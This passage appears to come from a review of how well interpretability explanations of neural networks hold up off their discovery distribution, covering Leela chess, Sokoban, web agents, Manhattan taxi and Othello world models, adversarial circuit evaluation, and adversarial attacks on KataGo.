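Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions, and the evidence supports that. But their filters raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, from 47% to 83%. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

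*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect for some patterns and almost none for others. An average over all the puzzles would hide most of this variation. A probe predicted the seventh move from the trained network's activations with low accuracy, though better than from an untrained network's activations.

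Cruz filtered the seven-move puzzles less strictly for difficulty, but Leela still had to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three correct moves. One exception to this selection for success was a set of positions Cruz composed with two different ways to force checkmate in two, which did not seem to occur among Lichess's 4 million puzzles. Leela sometimes chose neither, even in fairly simple positions. In one of these failures, L12H12 still attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of the two mating lines.

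### What the failed puzzles revealed

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such failures on a large scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They called these forgotten puzzles.

They then applied Jenner and colleagues' filters again, but kept the puzzles that Leela had forgotten. This gave 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 when they kept the solved ones. To make sure Leela could follow the winning line, they also kept only puzzles where it gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played.

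The model still used look-ahead. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and cutting the same attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than before, partly because the right move's probability started lower and so had less room to fall.

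Later layers overrode the right move in the forgotten puzzles. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention block, so the switch happened in the final MLP block. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, while Leela chose a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves with hand-written measures from another chess engine, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured safer ones.

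To test whether this caution caused the failures, they changed the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They had computed the direction of the change from ordinary games, not from puzzles. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved, and random changes of the same kind had much less effect. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence about how many of them the override explains, because with the same change Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making Leela more aggressive helps even when no layer had found the solution.

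Leela was trained to match the distribution of moves that a search would explore, not to solve puzzles, and that search could also have given most of its visits to the quiet move. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela the solution. The researchers think such positions most likely never came up in training.

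The last layer greatly improves Leela's play in ordinary games. When Sandmann and colleagues had Leela choose moves using the output from one layer earlier, its rating in their tournament fell from 2,268 to 1,670. With enough search, Leela also solves the puzzles whose solutions the late layers override, so the override matters more to someone relying on the network alone than to someone using the complete engine.

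The original selection had hidden all of this. Among difficult puzzles that Leela solves, researchers can estimate

Pr(look-ahead | solved),

but to predict Leela's moves from the presence of look-ahead, one needs

Pr(solved | look-ahead).

Every puzzle in the original set was solved, so the set contains no information about the second probability. A circuit made up of the look-ahead components alone could match Leela throughout that set and then predict the winning sacrifice on a forgotten puzzle, where Leela plays something safer. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two filtered sets combined, so this is not a minor exception among difficult puzzles. (It isn't an estimate of the second probability either, because neither set required look-ahead to be present.)

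Jenner and colleagues had good reason to select solved puzzles, since it is hard to look for a line of play without knowing which line the network is evaluating. Solved puzzles are suitable for showing that a mechanism exists, but researchers have to repeat the analysis on failures to find out when it determines the output, as Sandmann and colleagues did.

### Sokoban levels larger than those in training

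Discovery states can also come from the network's own play. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and the u in the imitation bound can be large. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) on 10×10 levels with four boxes. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next.

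The researchers ran the network on hard levels and trained probes to predict the direction in which a box would later leave each square. The probes predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activations to change the predicted direction, the network's action changed to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as successful if it worked for any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The activations therefore contain a plan that the network acts on.

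Even in this sample of the network's own play, the researchers left out the first five steps of each episode, because the plan is still forming then. The network most often walks in circles during those steps, apparently because this gives it more time to compute a plan. At the start of such a cycle, the probe's F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and false predictions) was 51%, compared with 68% at matching steps outside cycles. Making the network wait six steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the early cycles.

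*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained how the same network builds its plan. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number per square, and 59 of them, the path channels, store future moves. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

1. The network first activates a few path squares next to the boxes and the targets.
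2. Small patterns of weights, which apply at every square, extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A path that runs into a wall receives negative values. These spread back along the path and erase it, so that an alternative can develop.
4. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

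Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Four other networks trained from different starting points had similar channels and weights.

These weights are the same for every input, so the explanation might hold on levels of any size. The network's output layer accepts only 10×10 grids, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small readout that chose the same action as the original 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. They tested the modified network on a separate collection of levels.

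| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The planning mechanism clearly works on some levels much larger than those in training, up to three to four times the area. The drop in success rate on larger levels is harder to interpret, because those levels can also be harder and the readout makes mistakes. A simpler test used long zig-zag corridors, where the route is obvious. The network solved every n×n corridor up to n = 15 and none from n = 16 upwards, regardless of how much time it had to compute.

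The account of the mechanism helped to explain why the network failed on some larger levels. On a 40×40 level, the values in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets had never been far apart in training, so the weights had only needed to be strong enough for short distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of a level it had previously solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic.

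This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can hold in unfamiliar states, because the explanation led to a repair that worked there. It also shows that a correct description of the steps can lead to a wrong prediction. Someone who knew that the network extends paths square by square, but not how quickly the signal fades, would have expected it to solve the 16×16 corridor. The researchers also cannot say when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

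### Language-model agents

A language model acting as an agent also creates its own inputs. When it browses websites, for example, each action changes the page and adds to the history in the prompt. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write that most successful circuit explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that work on sequential decisions has mostly used toy environments or static settings. They tried the standard methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browsed live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of available actions on the page. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that did not exist.

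The changing inputs made activation patching difficult. The method needs two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, but valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to make matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. After one step, the two runs differed too much to compare.

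The agent's earlier actions also affected which information it relied on. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions, the agent's choice changed if the list was its only source. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history. A circuit found only on the first step of each task would not need to include this second route, and ablation with first-step prompts would not reveal the omission.

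Aghzal and colleagues did not find a small set of components responsible for the invented actions. The best of many combined interventions on attention heads and MLPs corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. A compact circuit could still exist, because they mostly tested components by amplifying them or adding noise and did not search exhaustively through subsets of edges.

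A probe did better, ranking a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. A second probe read the activations slightly later, where the agent begins to name the page element. Changing the activations along this probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when the researchers presented the same list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, prediction and correction both became much less effective. The result covers one model and one kind of failure, but the change in format was far smaller than the changes an agent encounters as it moves between websites.

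## States drawn at random

States drawn at random do not depend on how the network under study plays, whereas states from its own games do. If a program chooses moves by chance, positions after a blunder are equally common whichever network researchers study, so they can run the same test on several networks or on one network before and after further training. But researchers have to specify what is equally likely, because "at random" alone does not define a distribution.

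### Equally likely what?

One option is to make every state equally likely. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes sampling 2 million chess positions this way to estimate how many are legal, meaning that legal moves can reach them from the starting position. The project first had to define a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 positions that certainly includes every legal one, and 112,754 of the sampled positions, or 5.6%, were legal. If every square could hold any piece or none, there would be about 2 × 10^71 arrangements, and no practical sample would contain a legal position. For a network that reads the list of moves instead of the board, one also has to choose a history for each position.

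Another option is to play random moves from the opening position, with every legal move equally likely. All the resulting positions are reachable, but the games are not equally likely. Suppose White has two first moves, and Black has one reply to the first and nine replies to the second. The single game that begins with the first move occurs half of the time, and each of the other nine games occurs only one time in 18. Labelle, in *Statistics on random chess games*, corrects for this by weighting each game by the product of the numbers of legal moves at each turn.

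Researchers who use templates usually make every filler for a slot equally likely. A rare name then appears as often as a common one, and adding 1,000 rare names to the list changes the distribution even though the templates stay the same. Such a change can affect a circuit's score, as the copying experiment with common and rare words showed.

None of these distributions is likely to match the target distribution q, so the average disagreement on random states does not estimate L(q) unless people will rely on the circuit for random states. Some of the disagreement may come from states that can never occur. The sample may also contain few states where the decision is difficult. Of Labelle's 29 billion random games, 66% ended because the players had too few pieces left for a checkmate, and only 15% ended in checkmate. A sample of such games would probably contain very few positions like the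 puzzles in which Leela had to find a winning sacrifice.

### A model that ignores the board

A network, or a circuit, can do very well on random states without representing them at all. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows, and keep playing until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if the chosen column has room, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

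Now take a model that ignores all previous moves and gives every column a probability of 1/7. Its move is certain to be legal as long as no column is full. If n = 1,000, a column can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, and if all states are equally likely, the probability that no column is full is

(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 0.993.

The model therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board. If the players choose random legal columns instead, the columns fill at similar rates, so the first one typically isn't full until about move 6,700 of 7,000. About 96% of states have no full column, and all of the model's illegal moves come near the end of the game. A circuit that had lost all information about the board could score as well if researchers only checked whether its moves were legal.

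Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that look further ahead. Both count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

- The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if the continuations it accepts after one history are also acceptable to it after the other.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true differences that the model recognises, where a difference is a continuation that is legal from one state and illegal from the other.

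The model that ignores the board passes every compression test, because its predictions never change, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used these tests on transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan, on a street network with 4,580 intersections. They generated three training sets, in which each sequence consists of an origin, a destination, compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The models never received a map.

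- Shortest paths (2.9 million rides) connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides by the shortest route.
- Noisy shortest paths (31 million rides) do the same after adding random delays to the streets, to imitate traffic.
- Random walks (91 million rides) start at a random intersection and take a random street at each step, for a random length of up to 100. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

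On held-out rides, nearly 100% of each model's top predictions were legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. The models looked much worse on the new tests and on a detour test, in which the researchers overrode some of a model's moves. In the adversarial version, they substituted the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, while ensuring it could still reach the destination in time.

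| Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 10% detours | Valid rides with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The model trained on random walks did best by a wide margin. It also had the most data, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain its lead, since there were ten times as many noisy shortest paths as ordinary ones and they brought almost no improvement.

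Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's output. They had each model generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm that added a false street only when no real one fitted the route. Even for the random-walk model, the map contained many streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent and bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

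### The map inside the random-walk model

Those tests used only the models' outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that were at that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction in the residual stream per intersection. They then read the model's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

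They then checked whether the model uses these directions. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another intersection, one move from the destination. If the model acts on its encoded position, it should now choose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials. The directions also encode the streets. Passing an intersection's average activations through the model's output layer gave exactly the right set of legal moves in 99.4% of cases, and linear probes predicted which intersection each move leads to with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

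A second mechanism chooses among the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call it a goal compass because it encodes the direction of the destination and favours moves towards it. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

The evidence for a faithful map is strong for this model but does not extend to the other two. The same method could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one, and their streets were hard to recover too. The 2024 conclusion is therefore much better supported for them. Their high probe accuracy in the table is consistent with this, because a probe can pick up information that has little influence on the next move. In the shortest-path model, a probe read the position more accurately than the averaged directions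 did (92.3% against 53.9%), but editing the activations along the probe's directions redirected the model less often.

### Why a good map can still produce illegal moves

The random-walk model has more than 4,500 intersection directions, but 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions. Many of the directions therefore overlap (superposition), so activating one partly activates others. Normally the true intersection has by far the strongest signal. If that signal weakens or activity along other directions grows, a wrong intersection can end up with the strongest signal, and the model then favours moves that are legal there.

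Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The model also uses its positions over the last several moves, which usually helps it recover. An illegal move becomes likely when the right intersection's signal is so weak that an intersection with quite different streets can have a stronger one. Several wrong intersections can also promote an illegal move together, even when the right one still has the strongest signal.

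The position signal weakens when the destination is far away and when the route so far is unlikely. The interfering activity grows with the number of moves taken. The worst states are therefore those deep in a ride and still far from the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues define as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go. Random walks, which choose each street at random, hardly ever produce such states. They wander and double back, so the typical training ride ends only 9 moves from where it started, even if the ride was much longer. When researchers instead choose the origin and destination at random, as Vafa and colleagues did for their maps, the typical distance between them is 32 moves.

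Beckmann and colleagues call rides between such random endpoints the stress test. Deep-and-far states make up 5.4% of the states in the stress test but only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides. These are the same shares as for the hypothetical rare component earlier, so each deep-and-far state would get a weight of 54 in a reweighted average. The model made an illegal move in 8.5% of stress rides, and 57.4% of those moves came in deep-and-far states. An illegal move was about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other.

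When adversarial detours had a 75% chance of overriding each move with the least likely legal one, 25.6% of rides contained an illegal move. A single override did not noticeably disrupt the position signal. But the least likely legal move nearly always leads away from the destination, so repeated overrides push the taxi along very unusual routes into deep-and-far states. After 60 moves, the taxi was typically about 30 moves from its destination.

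The compression test measured much the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, and in every pair they could read the right intersection from the activations after both histories, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore came mainly from the long continuations, not from errors in representing where the two histories had led.

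### Restoring the position signal

If this explanation is right, cleaning up the position signal should restore legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues took the activations just before an illegal move and removed the activity that pointed to other intersections, leaving the true signal unchanged. This cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Strengthening the true signal also helped, while random edits of the same size had much less effect. Conversely, when they weakened the signal and added noise in states where the model had represented its position correctly, it began to make illegal moves.

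They also reinforced the true position after every move of a ride.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(The detour baseline is higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues had measured, but their figure had a standard error of 5 percentage points.)

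The reinforcement prevented about two thirds of the failures in the stress test but only about a quarter of those in the detour test. A weak position signal is a major cause of the illegal moves, but the edit leaves most of the detour failures unexplained. It also requires someone to track the taxi's true position and supply it to the model, so it shows that the map still works in these states and not that the model could use it unaided.

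Suppose a researcher had studied this model only on ordinary rides and concluded that it makes legal moves because the direction for the current intersection promotes the moves available there. The explanation would have been correct, and editing the activations would have confirmed it. But it would have wrongly predicted legal moves after 70 moves with 30 still to go, because it leaves out how strong the position signal has to be and what weakens it. Only one ordinary state in 1,000 could have revealed this omission. The Sokoban network's fading path signals are a similar case, where a correct account of a mechanism can omit the conditions under which the mechanism fails.

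Two models with equally good maps can also differ in how reliably they use them. Beckmann and colleagues tested a narrower model trained on the same random walks as the large model, but for six passes instead of one. Its map was about as good as the large model's on most measures and worse on some. Yet in the stress test, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal on only 0.56% of the narrower model's steps, compared with 1.52% for the large model, and 96.7% of the narrower model's rides stayed legal.

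### Othello: random games and championship games

Random training data also seemed to produce a better internal model in Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to predict the next move from the previous moves. One training set came from about 140,000 championship games, and the other was 20 million synthetic games. They describe the synthetic games both as uniform samples from all complete games and as sequences of random legal moves. These would be different distributions, as in chess, and sequences of random moves are much easier to generate.

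| | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares that the best probe misread | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression score | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |

The last three rows come from Vafa and colleagues, who tested the same two models. The compression and distinction scores may be somewhat unfair to the championship model. It learned to predict expert moves, so it can give a legal but bad move a probability below the 1% threshold, and the tests count that move as rejected. This objection does not apply to the detour test, which checks only whether the moves are legal. Replacing 1% of moves with random legal ones reduced the championship model's valid games from 100% to 66%.

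The synthetic model also did well on games outside its training distribution. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and on the full test set only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal. They also tested boards that no legal game can produce, by editing the model's activations to change a single square and comparing its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.59 to 0.06 on these boards, and from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable ones. Unreachable states are irrelevant to L(q), but they can be a demanding test of whether a mechanism works as described.

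The Othello comparison has the same weakness as the taxi comparison, because the synthetic training set was more than 100 times as large. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) varied the kind and number of training games in chess. After an opening from its own training data, each model played Black against an opponent that chose random legal moves. The paper reports how often the model eventually chose an illegal move.

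| Training games | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 82.3% |
| 10 million random games | 67.3% |
| 16 million human games | 10.7% |

Here training on random games had no advantage, even with the same number of games. But the model trained on human games had started from familiar openings, and Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its preference for good moves kept bringing it back to familiar positions. When they replaced the openings with random legal moves, its failure rate rose to 24.4% after 20 such moves, 36.0% after 40 and 49.5% after 60. They did not report the same test for the models trained on random games, so it is unclear which kind of training would do better from the same random openings.

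Random games are also subject to any limit that the researchers build into them. Balogh and Jelasity's training games all had at most 150 moves, and many of the models they trained to give every legal move the same probability suddenly became very unreliable in longer games.

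## States searched for because the circuit fails there

Random sampling rarely turns up the states where a circuit does worst, so researchers can search for them instead. The aim is to find

max l(s) over all states s in A,

where l(s) is the disagreement between circuit and model, and A is the set of states that the search may use. (The adversarial detours through Manhattan were a simple search of this type, but for a model's illegal moves, not for a circuit's disagreement with its model.)

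What a result means depends on A, the set of states searched. If A contains every possible string of 20 tokens, a search will probably find very large disagreement on gibberish, which hardly matters to someone who uses the circuit on English sentences. If A contains only sentences from the discovery templates, a large disagreement is much more damaging, because those are the sentences the circuit is supposed to explain. In a game, researchers can limit A to positions that come up when the model chooses its own moves against some opponent, so that any failure they find could happen in actual play.

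The search method determines how close the worst failure found comes to the true worst case. Checking every state gives the exact answer but is feasible only for small sets. Random sampling finds the worst case in the sample. A directed search, such as training an opponent to cause failures, can find worse cases in the same number of trials, but the states it visits do not come from a chosen distribution.

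### The worst of a million prompt pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's adversarial circuit evaluation is a mild form of searching for failures, since they sampled prompts at random and then inspected the worst cases. They tested three published circuits: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and one from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation (docstrings) with the name of the next function parameter. For each task they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all million combinations.

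This free pairing is harsher than the original, in which the two IOI prompts differ only in the names, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a million pairs matched the original way.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean disagreement | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
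| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model assigns a probability of 100% to one answer, a disagreement of 0.59 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%. At 5.15 the probability is 0.6%, and at 14.64 it is less than one in two million.

They defend the free pairing by arguing that, according to the published explanation, the IOI circuit finds the right name without using the place or the object, so changing these should make no difference. But the researchers who found the circuit had kept the place and object constant, so the circuit never had to include components that carry this information. The original pairing is therefore the fairer test of the circuit as a list of edges, while the free pairing tests whether place and object are really irrelevant. The IOI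 circuit does badly on both. Even with the original pairing, its maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above its mean.

The circuit also fails differently on the free pairs than on the original pairing. The worst free pair has the clean prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, so "them" would be a sensible answer to that prompt. It seems to have come from the components outside the circuit. In the ten worst cases listed for the original pairing, the circuit repeats the subject, so that Rachel gives a basketball to "Rachel".

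Many of the worst IOI prompts involve romantic objects. Six of the ten worst free pairs have clean prompts that mention a kiss or a necklace, though four of these use the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different corrupted prompts. Grouping all the pairs by object gave better evidence. The highest disagreements were especially large for "kiss" and "necklace", but some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they have not identified those parts. The dataset has eight equally likely objects, so about a quarter of the prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and the object alone cannot explain failures that are much rarer than that.

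Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, for a function with "file" among its parameters. With that prompt, the circuit tends to predict "file", even though the clean prompt doesn't contain it. This suggests a problem with searching over pairs, since a clean prompt might have a disagreement of 12 with one unlucky corrupted prompt and 3 with most others. To find the states the circuit explains badly, it is better to average each clean prompt's disagreement over corrupted prompts, then look for the highest average.

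The greater-than circuit was much more robust. In its ten worst free pairs, its most likely answer always matched the model's. The largest disagreements came from pairing a clean prompt whose year is late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, which allows nearly any ending. With the original pairing, the worst case was a prompt about sanctions that began in 1520. The model ranked 30, 25 and 40 highest, while the circuit ranked 21, 23 and 22 highest. All six are valid, so the circuit captured the comparison but apparently not the model's tendency to favor round numbers.

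### A bound on percentiles

The largest value in a random sample can only rise as the sample grows, but percentiles are easier to pin down. Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the disagreement, so that a proportion p of all draws lie below it. Sort n independent measurements from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This estimate is too low only if at least that many measurements came from below x_p. The number that do so has a binomial distribution, so

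Pr(estimate ≥ x_p) = Pr[Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1] ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²).

The exact formula requires 1,049 measurements to estimate the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence. The estimate is the sixth-highest value, and one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of draws from the same distribution exceed it. The simpler exponential bound requires 59,915 measurements for the same guarantee.

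The million pairs are not independent, because each clean prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting them as 1,000 independent measurements, a conservative count that gives 93% confidence at the same percentile and margin.

The bound needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution. However, it does not limit how bad the worst 1% can be, and it applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. The target distribution q might consist entirely of states from that 1%. The bound also does not apply to a directed search, because the states it finds are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

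### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

A much more determined search took place in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

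Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents for the sole purpose of beating KataGo.

1. They let a new, randomly initialised network play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. During its own tree search, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights.
3. The opponent trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
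4. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more visits.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this opponent. So the researchers repeated the search against KataGo with the new rule.

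This time the opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surround and capture it. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The opponent is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a lost game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

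One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

These results show that KataGo evaluates some positions wrongly. They don't measure l(s), which is the gap between a circuit and KataGo. One could search for circuit failures with the same training method by rewarding the opponent for reaching positions where l(s) is high.

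The result still matters for any account of KataGo's judgement based on games against itself. Suppose a researcher used such games to find a circuit that predicts whether a group will survive, and described it as counting the group's liberties. On cyclic groups, the circuit might make the same mistake as the full network, in which case it would be faithful but the description would be wrong. Or it might lack whatever causes the mistake and judge the group correctly, in which case l(s) would be high. Either way, someone relying on the description would expect KataGo to judge these groups correctly. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has estimated that large cycles of the relevant kind probably occur in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000, so the games used to find the circuit might contain hardly any positions that could reveal the problem.

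### What differs inside the network

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for where the misjudgement arises by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. In each pair, one position contained a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

In layer 26 of a network with about 40 layers, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the position fixed and compared this network with a later version trained on cyclic positions. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels did not behave unusually.

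This evidence is promising, but the researchers only compared activations and did not edit these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The cause may also lie in earlier layers, because on one cyclic position the versions with and without the extra training began to differ clearly at about layer 16, and especially from layers 21 and 22. If the channels in layer 26 do contribute to the misjudgement and are otherwise unimportant, a method that prunes by average effect on ordinary games could easily remove them.

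Wu suspects that the network passes counts of liberties from each stone to its neighbours. This can give the right total in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way round and include the same liberties repeatedly. This would explain why the mistake disappears when someone breaks the ring, but nobody has fully traced the algorithm.

### Retraining and fresh attacks

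Starting in December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself began from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against the newest large network playing without search. But after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the opponent further against the updated versions, it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

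The same thing happened with later versions. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the follow-up work, reports that a new cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack to the training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another opponent, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They had also found a different weakness in the December network, which would give away two stones for no benefit, apparently because it did not account for a rule against repeating positions that would stop it from recapturing.

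Two other defences left KataGo vulnerable. The first alternated nine times between training an opponent and retraining KataGo against it. With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent still won 42% of games against the last version at 65,536 visits. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer. The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic opponent, also at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not depend on the convolutional design, which makes Wu's explanation less likely to be complete.

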